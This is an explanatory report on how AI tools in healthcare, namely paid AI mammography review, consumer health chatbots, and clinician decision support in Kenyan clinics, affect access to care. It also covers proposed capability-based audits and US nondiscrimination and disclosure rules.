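Companies that read mammograms with AI charge patients directly. RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres, began offering the service in 2023 for $60 and later cut the price to $40, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*. Rayus, another chain, also charges $40. SimonMed charges $50, or $90 with an analysis of calcium in the breast arteries that may indicate heart disease.

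Over 12 months, ten practices offered 747,604 women an AI review of their screening mammograms for a fee. For women who paid, a second radiologist reviewed the case if the AI and the first radiologist disagreed. Researchers from DeepHealth, the RadNet subsidiary that makes the software, reported the results in a conference abstract, *Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography*.

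| | Paid for AI | Did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 23% | 77% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.95 | 4.15 |
| Women called back for more imaging | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Share of callbacks that found cancer | 5.4% | 4.6% |

The share of women who paid for AI rose to 33% in the final month, and RadNet later put it at about 40%. Cancer detection was 43% higher among women who paid, but they were at higher risk. *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the researchers attributed 21 percentage points of the difference to the programme and 22 to differences in who chose to enrol. The programme would therefore account for about 0.9 of the 1.8 additional cancers detected per 1,000 women.

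The product's own developers estimated that split, and they did not assign women to the service at random. The estimate also includes the effect of the second radiologist's review, so it does not measure the AI's contribution alone. A later RadNet analysis compared nearly 209,000 women who had the AI service with nearly 371,000 who did not, according to Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening*. DeepHealth reports that the analysis found a similar increase in detection (21.6%).

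If the benefit is real, women who cannot afford the $40 charge miss out on it. *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* reports that in a survey at one medical centre, 52.0% of patients of high socioeconomic status said they would pay extra for AI to check their scans, compared with 28.1% of those of low status. Constance Lehman, a breast-imaging researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, told KFF Health News that charging patients "isn't a model that will support equity". Gregory Sorensen of DeepHealth replied that RadNet aims to stop charging once insurers start paying.

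Evidence from 3D mammography, which some practices also introduced at an extra charge, supports Lehman's concern. According to HealthDay (2025), when a fee for it ended, use rose more among patients from disadvantaged areas than among others, so a modest fee can evidently keep people from getting a test. Gaps between groups remained even without the fee.

A woman who can afford the $40 fee may still struggle to pay for follow-up tests. The AI group had 21 more callbacks per 1,000 women. *HHS breast cancer screening plan* (Gounder, 2026) explains that what a woman pays for the next scan depends on her plan, her state and whether she has Medicare.

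### What insurers cover in late 2026

Insurers can pay for AI eye screening and the heart scan analysis through permanent billing codes. In November 2021, Medicare set its office rate for the heart scan analysis at $930.34, about 20 times its rate for the eye test. Medicare can also make temporary extra payments for new technology used with hospital inpatients. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022) gives the example of up to $1,040 per stroke case for software that detects blocked arteries.

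Insurers generally still don't pay separately for AI mammography. In October 2026, the radiologist Amy Patel warned that this could worsen unequal access, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could AI Deepen the Disparities with Breast Imaging Access?* (2026). Some companies are moving further towards selling to patients. WFSU's *AI tools for predicting breast cancer risk are heading straight to consumers* (2026) describes one that markets a mammogram-based AI analysis of future cancer risk directly to the public.

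Insurers have some reason to wait. Wu and colleagues point out that early trials of older computer-aided mammography suggested that it improved detection by up to 20%, but later research found no tangible benefit to women. At $40 a woman, finding 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women would cost about $44,000 per cancer, not counting the additional scans. Finding more cancers also does not by itself show that fewer women die. A randomised trial could settle whether insurers should cover the service. Until then, women who pay the fee may benefit less than the early figures suggest, and women who can't afford it don't have that choice.

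## Health chatbots for people who cannot reach a doctor

A chatbot such as ChatGPT needs only a phone or computer, and people can use it for free at any hour, whereas AI eye screening needs a clinic with a camera and the extra mammogram reading usually costs $40 or more. About a third of American adults ask chatbots about their health, and poorer users are far more likely than richer ones to say they did so because they could not pay for a doctor. But in a British experiment with models from 2024, people who used a chatbot were no better at deciding what to do about an illness than people who mostly relied on web searches or their own knowledge. One of the same models reduced clinicians' errors at low-cost clinics in Kenya, where patients could also get an examination, a test and a prescription, though a later trial there found no significant improvement in patients' health.

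### The case for chatbots

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argues in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that chatbots can help people who live far from care or need information when clinics are closed. More than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. In the United States, seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defines as 8am to 5pm. The share is high partly because 15 of the day's 24 hours fall outside that window, though people sleep through many of them. A parent whose child has a fever at 10pm can describe the symptoms and get an answer at once, without needing insurance.

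OpenAI also reports over 580,000 health messages a week in late 2025 from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. But its state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, so the weekly figure may be a monthly one. Wyoming had the highest rate, at 4.15%, which appears to be the share of the state's health messages that came from hospital deserts. If so, even in Wyoming about 96% of health messages came from people within 30 minutes' drive of a hospital. The counts show that people in remote places use chatbots for health, but not how many of them cannot reach a doctor, because one person can send many messages and a town without a hospital may still have a doctor.

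Chatbots may also help people get ordinary care. Users send ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, for instance to compare plans or understand a bill. OpenAI describes a man in Seattle with a rare clotting disease whose insurer refused to cover a treatment his clinician had recommended. He used ChatGPT to compile research for an appeal, and won. OpenAI chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often such appeals succeed. But similar help with forms could matter in Nebraska, where most people who lost Medicaid at renewal had not supplied information the state requested.

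OpenAI concedes that AI "will not, on its own, reopen a shuttered hospital". Its later policy paper, *keeping patients first*, repeats both the hopeful claim and this limit.

### Who asks chatbots about their health

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. The figure was 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Insured and uninsured adults were about equally likely to have asked about physical health, but 30% of uninsured adults had asked about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults.

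Age probably explains part of this gap, since younger adults are more likely to be uninsured and to ask AI about their mental health. Another possible reason is that a chatbot comes closer to replacing a therapist than a doctor, because conversation is a large part of mental healthcare but a small part of treating diabetes or a broken wrist.

In May 2026, KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults and found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The share was about three in ten at every income level.

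A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June found that 34% used chatbots for health (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Use rose with income, from 28% of lower-income adults to 33% of middle-income adults and 48% of upper-income adults (Pew Research Center, *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely...*). On these figures, the people most likely to use chatbots for health are also among those most likely to have a doctor.

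Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults in late 2025 and asked those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days why. The table gives some of their answers, from West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI...* (2026).

| Reason for using AI | Share of recent users |
|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 71% |
| Wanted to do research before seeing a doctor | 59% |
| Wanted help outside business hours | 42% |
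| Did not want to pay for a visit | 27% |
| Had no time to make an appointment | 21% |
| Had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider | 21% |
| Could not access a doctor or other provider | 16% |
| Could not pay for a visit | 14% |

Poorer users are far more likely to turn to AI because of cost. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 32% of those with household incomes under $24,000 had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. In the KFF poll from February and March, 32% of users with incomes under $40,000 gave being unable to afford a provider as a major reason for using AI, compared with 19% of all users. Among users under 30, 38% gave having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. The KFF subgroup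 figures are rough because only 458 respondents had used AI for health.

KFF's figures imply that about 6% of all adults (19% of the 32% who used AI) used it largely because they could not afford a doctor. Pew found that 22% of adults used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost, but some of them may have a doctor and prefer not to pay for a visit about a rash.

Other users are short of time. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She asks chatbots whether an ailment justifies taking time off to see a doctor. Wilson has a full-time job and has seen a specialist, so she has some of what Ratti and Graves say access depends on. Her working hours still make a visit hard to fit in.

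### Advice and care

How much a chatbot helps people who cannot reach a doctor depends on what they need. Someone who wants to understand a laboratory result may need only an explanation. Someone with high blood pressure needs a measurement, a prescription, a pharmacy and follow-up checks, and a chatbot cannot supply any of these by itself. The chatbot is a resource for both, but controlling blood pressure depends on many more conversion factors than understanding a laboratory result does.

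In one of OpenAI's own success stories, Ayrin Santoso, who lives in San Francisco, described her mother's sudden loss of vision to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother, in Indonesia, measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. The warning may have been crucial, since the family had blamed tiredness. But it would have done much less for someone who could not measure her blood pressure and had no hospital she could reach or afford.

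Advice also has some value in itself. In the Gallup survey, 46% of users said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider. Under Jennifer Prah Ruger's account of health capability, this would be a gain in health agency even if the patient's health did not change. But this confidence mainly benefits people who have a provider to talk to.

Many users get care as well as advice. KFF found that 58% of adults who had asked AI about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about physical health and 21% had asked without following up, so more than half of those who asked did not see a provider afterwards. Some had no need to, since people also ask chatbots about subjects such as diet and exercise.

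Gallup's data are more worrying, because 14% of recent users said AI's advice had led them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made. Skipping the visit saved them time and money if the advice was right, but if it was wrong, they missed care they could have got.

That question leaves out people who could not have seen a doctor anyway, and they may have the most to gain. Suppose a man without insurance has three health problems and can afford one appointment a year. A chatbot that reliably identified which one needed a doctor would help him get much more from that appointment.

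A company can connect its chatbot to clinicians who prescribe drugs or order tests, which gives patients some of the care that a chatbot alone cannot provide. But somebody has to pay for the clinician, the drug and the test, so income and insurance again affect who gets this care.

### The Oxford experiment

The man with one appointment would also have to describe his symptoms well and recognise good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people can do this. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

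From August to October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The remaining participants could use anything they would normally use at home, and most searched the web or relied on what they knew. This is a good comparison for someone who cannot reach a doctor, because these are the free alternatives to a chatbot.

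When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

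The models performed worse with users partly because users left out symptoms. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information.

Accuracy fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Users' choices among them were only slightly more accurate, with 39% of the conditions in their final answers correct.

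The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Someone who fears a hospital bill may be especially ready to accept the second answer. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

These results may not hold for today's chatbots, because developers have since released much stronger models. A better model could ask about missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation, which would reduce both kinds of loss. Participants were also acting out an illness, and people may describe their own symptoms more carefully.

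More medical knowledge may not be enough, though, because more than half of the loss came after a model had already named a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues also found that a model's score on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did with it, and that conversations with simulated patients did not predict this much better. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with people using current chatbots to find out how much has changed.

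### AI for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit. A green mark means the model has found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice the officer can open or ignore. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

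Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and patients paid cash for more than 40% of them. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in each kind of error and the number of visits needed to prevent one. The error rates in the table follow from those two figures. Treatment errors fell by 12.7%, and preventing one took 13.9 visits, so the treatment error rate without the tool was 1 ÷ (13.9 × 0.127) = 57%.

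| Type of error | Visits with an error, no AI | Visits with an error, AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool made a useful difference, but the doctors still found errors in the treatment of about half the patients. The reductions in errors may partly reflect better record-keeping, because the doctors judged care from written notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. OpenAI paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

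Patients in the AI group did not clearly feel better than the others. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference that small could be due to chance, and about six in ten patients did not respond.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that focused on patients' health and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a large benefit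 is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

Treatment failures were rare in both groups, so any difference was hard to detect. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital stays. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. However, the officers had fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases.

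### What the clinics had that a chatbot user lacks

Penda's officers could examine patients and send them to a laboratory and a pharmacy on the same site. If an officer had not recorded a patient's vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, the tool issued a red warning and the officer could then measure them. A chatbot can ask someone at home for the same readings, but that person may not have a thermometer or a blood-pressure monitor.

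The officers could also refer patients elsewhere. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool alerted a clinician named Njeri to a child's illness that she says she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medication. A parent using a chatbot might have received the same warning, but would then have had to find a doctor to act on it.

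Penda also trained its officers to use the tool. At first, their visits ended with an unresolved red warning almost as often as those of colleagues who could not see the warnings. After Penda coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers, the share of such visits fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. If trained clinicians needed this much help to act on good advice, it is not surprising that the participants in the Oxford experiment struggled.

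Even a well-equipped clinic may not provide good care. In the later trial, officers in both groups classed about half of the patients they assessed for type 2 diabetes as at risk, but tested fewer than 6% of those patients.

Patients' opinions don't reliably show whether advice is good. In the Pew survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. But Korom and colleagues found that Penda patients were less likely to look for care elsewhere after receiving an inappropriate drug (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients may have judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they expected.

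In the later trial, running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, while antibiotics cost more than $3.70 on average. An American who cannot reach a doctor can get the model's advice for free, but still has to find and pay for the examination, tests and drugs.

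## A proposed audit, and what the law covers

Developers could catch some access problems before release by asking what patients need to benefit from a tool. Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit built around that question. It could uncover assumptions that an accuracy test would miss, for example that everyone who receives frozen meals has a freezer. But the audit is voluntary and sets no pass mark. US law forbids hospitals to discriminate through the tools they use in patient care, but only on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It does not cover discrimination by insurance, job, income or place of residence. In October 2026, the federal government decided to stop requiring vendors of certified record systems to disclose how their predictive tools work.

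### Two questions and four steps

The audit asks which conversion factors people must have to benefit from a tool, and how the tool's design takes those factors into account. Ratti and Graves want philosophers and social scientists to work out what users need. A technical investigation then shows what the developers did about it. The audit begins once the company has a preliminary version of the tool, and it has four steps:

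1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool. They include standard documents such as a model card, which summarises what a model is for and how well it performs.
2. Software searches the documents for passages that deal with conversion factors or assume something about them. The auditor chooses the search terms with other experts.
3. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company compare these passages with their own account of what users need. They can also run standard fairness tests, for instance by race or sex.
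4. The auditors discuss the results with the developers, perhaps in a workshop, and look for ways to improve the design.

The search in step 2 is weak because developers seldom write down what they take for granted. A team that assumes everyone has a freezer will probably not mention freezers, so the auditors would have to think of freezers themselves and notice the omission. A current language model could help by listing a design's unstated assumptions, but somebody would still have to compare the list with how patients live.

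### Choosing patients for meal delivery

Ratti and Graves illustrate the audit with an invented company that delivers customised meals to people with diabetes. The company agrees on selection criteria with insurers and healthcare providers, then builds an AI tool that uses health records to pick the patients likely to benefit most.

The company would probably define its goal as better health, such as lower blood sugar. Ratti and Graves want it to consider health agency too, because adults choose what they eat and may not eat the meals. They suggest that the criteria include signs of motivation. They also see good candidates in people who cannot travel to shops that sell nutritious food. But the company may wrongly assume that everyone has freezer space and a microwave, which people who are homeless or in insecure housing may lack.

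Predicting motivation from health records is risky because the easiest signs to find are kept appointments and refilled prescriptions. As with no-show scores, a patient who misses these because she has no car could look unmotivated, even though her lack of transport is a reason to deliver food to her.

When the company acquires data, the auditors would ask what the records show about patients' housing, transport and money, and whose records the developers left out for being incomplete. A health record is unlikely to show whether someone owns a freezer, so the company may need to ask patients.

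Missing values can unintentionally exclude people. Suppose the programme takes patients whose average blood sugar (HbA1c) is above 8%, and the mean among patients with a result is 7.5%. If the developers fill every gap with that mean, the tool will reject every patient without a result. Some of them will have high blood sugar because they could not get to a clinic. Ratti and Graves propose that auditors and developers discuss whether poor access explains the gaps before deciding how to fill them.

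The modelling stage can also remove information about access. Developers sometimes compress many inputs into a few, and Ratti and Graves warn that this may discard access as "noise". Principal component analysis, a common method, keeps the combinations of inputs that vary most between patients. A yes-or-no input has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of patients for whom the answer is yes. If 4% of patients have no fixed address, the variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.038, compared with 0.25 for a trait that half of them have. The method is therefore more likely to drop the housing input, even if housing determines whether a patient can use the meals. Rescaling the inputs to equal variance helps, but the method can still drop an input that correlates little with the others.

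At validation, the company has to decide what counts as success. If it relies on home blood-sugar tests, it assumes patients have a level of knowledge about their own health that Ratti and Graves think few people have. They suggest follow-up surveys and a comparison with cheaper options, such as giving people nutritional information. They would also count what poor selection costs in meals for people who did not benefit and in extra healthcare for people who would have benefited but were not chosen.

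Counting only these costs could lead the company to exclude the people the audit is meant to protect. Suppose a year of meals costs $2,000 per person, and 20 of the 100 patients chosen cannot store or heat them. The company wastes $40,000. If those meals would have helped 20 other patients, and each now needs $1,500 of extra care, the total cost is $70,000. The company could reduce this to zero by choosing only people with a freezer and a microwave. Homeless patients would then get nothing, and the company would not count this as a loss because frozen meals would not have helped them.

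The company could instead bring those patients ready-to-eat meals. Ratti and Graves suggest a constraint that would push it to do this, such as ensuring that everyone has access to one nutritious meal a day. Without such a constraint, a company can use its knowledge of who lacks a conversion factor to avoid those people as easily as to serve them.

### Whether ordinary fairness tests would be enough

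A critic could say that developers need only record access to care and test for differences by access, as they would by race or sex. Zink, Luan and Chen did almost exactly this with their diabetes model and found a gap without analyzing capabilities.

Ratti and Graves reply that fairness has many measures, some of which exclude one another, so a company that picks whichever is convenient avoids the ethical question. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients with good access and 40 of 100 with poor access would benefit from the meals. In each group, a tool finds 80% of the patients who would benefit, and 80% of the patients it picks would benefit. It therefore wrongly picks 4 of the 80 patients with good access who would not benefit (5%), and 8 of the 60 with poor access (13%). The developers can equalise these error rates only by making one of the other two measures unequal.

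Someone has to choose, but that may not require a new kind of audit. With free meals, missing a patient who would benefit is usually worse for patients than sending meals to one who would not, so a developer could reasonably prioritize equal sensitivity after a short discussion.

A stronger defence of the audit is that a tool's predictions can pass a fairness test while patients still fail to benefit. The meal company's tool could identify high blood sugar equally well in patients with and without freezers, but the meals would still spoil in homes without one. A test that compared patients' health afterwards would reveal the problem only once the company had delivered the food, while the audit could find it earlier. Ratti and Graves include fairness tests in step 3 of the audit.

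Both methods work poorly when nobody has recorded access. Ratti and Graves suggest inferring conversion factors from the available data and paying attention to what is missing, but they offer no method for people without records. Their four steps also give patients no definite role. The follow-up surveys they mention would reach only people already in the meal programme. Interviewing a few eligible patients beforehand could reveal who has no freezer.

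### An audit without a pass mark

The audit does not define how much unequal benefit is too much. Ratti and Graves defend this by arguing that ethical values are hard to turn into benchmarks, and that an audit should both check developers' work and make them think. They take the relevant capabilities from Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, and acknowledge that her threshold for an acceptable level is unclear. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the meal tool was ready for use, and the audit would not resolve their disagreement.

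A scored assessment is easier to compare between companies. Wagon, Nißen and Kowatsch (2026), in *Health equity readiness index for digital health organizations*, offer one with 15 questions about matters such as strategy, data and work with communities. A company answers each on a scale from 1 to 4, and its score is

index = (total − 15) ÷ 45 × 100

A company that gives itself a 3 on nine questions and a 2 on six has a total of 39 and an index of 53. This puts it just inside the third of four levels, "Developing Capacity", which begins above 50.

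The score is clear, but it describes the company rather than any of its tools. A company with good policies could still deliver frozen meals to people without freezers. The score also depends on the company's own answers. The 124 people who tried the assessment gave it average ratings of at least 4.39 out of 5, but those ratings do not show that it improved anyone's access to care. RISED, the framework that requires a model's ranking to match an independent measure of need, comes closer to setting a pass mark for a tool.

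Ratti and Graves also chose to make their audit internal and voluntary. They call it "soft ethics", meaning guidance on what developers should do beyond what the law requires. They think internal audits are better at prompting discussion of the design. This is a good reason to have an internal audit, but they do not address the resulting conflict of interest. The company employs the auditors, can keep their findings private and need not act on them. Outside researchers revealed the fault in the spending-based risk score when hospitals were already using it. A hospital could reduce the conflict by refusing to buy any tool whose audit it could not read.

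Ratti and Graves report no trial of their procedure. A useful trial would give the same unfinished tool to several teams, have some do the full audit and others only fairness tests, and compare the problems they found. It would also need to check whether the developers fixed those problems.

### A capability framework tested with users

Researchers have applied the capability approach to finished products. *CARE* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the Capability Approach for Reproductive Equity, a framework for tools that answer questions about sexual and reproductive health.

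Designers using CARE start from the outcome they want and work backwards. If they want people to make informed decisions about contraception, they identify the capabilities this requires and then the conversion factors, such as health literacy, stigma and trust in AI. Last, they decide what the tool should provide, such as answers at a suitable reading level with sources the user can check. Researchers evaluating an existing tool follow the same steps in the opposite order, from the tool to what users can do.

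Zhong and colleagues tried the evaluation with 12 people aged 18 to 62. The tools were ChatGPT-4o mini, Google Search and Layla's Got You, a sexual-health chatbot that does not use a large language model. To decide what such tools should support, the researchers took 369 questions that experts had answered on the website Bedsider, sorted them into 11 categories and linked each to capabilities on Nussbaum's list.

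The same design feature, such as tone, answer format or the way a tool organised its sources, helped some participants and limited others, depending partly on their profession, gender and experience with AI. Zhong and colleagues explain that a concise answer may help one person act but discourage another from checking its sources. An average rating for usability or accuracy could hide both effects.

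Twelve people are enough to show that users can respond differently, but not how common each response is. The framework does supply evidence from the people who use the tool, which Ratti and Graves's four steps lack. The paper acknowledges that acting on a chatbot's guidance takes money, literacy, trust and social safety. A larger study could follow users for several months and record who got the contraception they had chosen.

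### Whom the US rule protects

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the rule's general prohibition, which covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Since 1 May 2025, Section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these traits, and then to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

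Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the rule covers any tool, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Even a paper flowchart for sorting emergency patients counts, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. A model that helps a hospital choose patients for extra care would probably count too. Nebraska's work check probably would not, because it decides who has insurance rather than what care they get, although Section 1557's broader ban on discrimination still applies to state Medicaid programmes. A chatbot used at home falls outside the tool rule unless a covered organisation uses it to support clinical decisions.

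The protected traits do not include insurance status, employment, income or place of residence. "National origin" includes the country or world region a person or their ancestors came from, but not whether they live in a rural county. If a hospital found that its diabetes model missed more cases among uninsured patients, this rule would not require it to correct the problem unless the problem also amounted to discrimination based on a protected trait.

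The duty to identify risk still covers many models, including the spending-based score, because medical software often uses age or sex as an input. A model that used only distance from the clinic, past absences and insurance would not trigger the duties to identify and reduce risk, even if those inputs were closely correlated with race. The general ban would still apply to it.

A reasonable argument against simply adding income to the list is that Medicaid selects people by income, and a clinic may want to offer free transport only to poorer patients. A broader law would need to allow programmes like these while stopping a hospital from giving poor patients less care.

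French law shows that a country can protect more of these traits. Article 225-1 of the Penal Code lists place of residence and vulnerability caused by a person's economic situation as protected traits. The Public Health Code also forbids health professionals to refuse patients because they have state-supported cover for people on low incomes. These provisions cover discrimination in general and don't require anyone to audit an AI tool, but if a tool passed over a patient because of her postcode, she could at least cite place of residence as a protected trait.

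### Changes to discrimination law since 2025

The American rule on decision tools, section 92.210 of the 2024 regulation, was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court struck down parts of the regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions "remain in force", and the court did not strike down section 92.210.

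A separate change may make the rule harder to use against unequal results. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group, even unintentionally. Paula Stannard, director of the department's civil rights office, said HHS would not pressure organisations to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The office will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination.

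This matters for access because income and insurance correlate with race. A tool that gives low priority to people who rarely see a doctor may disadvantage Black patients without anyone intending it. Disparate impact was the most direct way for the department to challenge such a tool under Title VI. Patients themselves have been unable to sue on this basis since a 2001 Supreme Court decision (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*).

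It is unclear how far the change affects the rule on decision tools. Section 1557 takes its protected grounds from Title VI and other civil rights laws, so a hospital might argue that only intentional racial discrimination now counts. But LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, describes the July changes as limited to Title VI. Section 92.210 also has its own wording about the risk of discrimination.

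HHS also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving inadequately. The removal could make it legally riskier for a clinic to use the scheduling method that minimises waits for the racial group expected to wait longest. A method that protected patients who lack transport would not use race.

### The end of required AI disclosures

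Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, federally certified record systems have had to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool the vendor supplies. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how its developers tested it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

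These disclosures, often called AI model cards, covered much of what Ratti and Graves ask developers to document in step 1, though they were not an audit of conversion factors. A hospital with many uninsured patients could have used them to check whether a model had been trained only on data from insured ones.

In December 2025, HHS's health-technology office, ONC, proposed ending the requirement. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The concern about usefulness is reasonable, since a list of 31 facts does not help patients if no one at the hospital reads it. But the requirement had had less than a year to show a benefit.

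The final rule, published in October 2026, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, whereas the proposal would have removed 34, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC still kept its plan to end the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The whole rule is projected to save $1.55 billion. Most of it takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

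Other federal agencies cover only parts of the problem. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI medical devices before sale, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive claims. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies alongside the federal rules for hospital AI and identifies weak protection of equity as one of four main gaps. The paper appeared 12 days before ONC announced the final rule, and still lists ONC's disclosure requirement as an existing safeguard.

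Under Section 1557, a hospital must still try to find out whether a tool uses age, sex or another protected trait, even though the certification programme will no longer require the vendor to provide that information. The hospital can demand that information in a contract, along with the tool's results for uninsured or rural patients. A large hospital system has a better chance of getting such terms than a small independent hospital, which may also have no one to check what the vendor provides.
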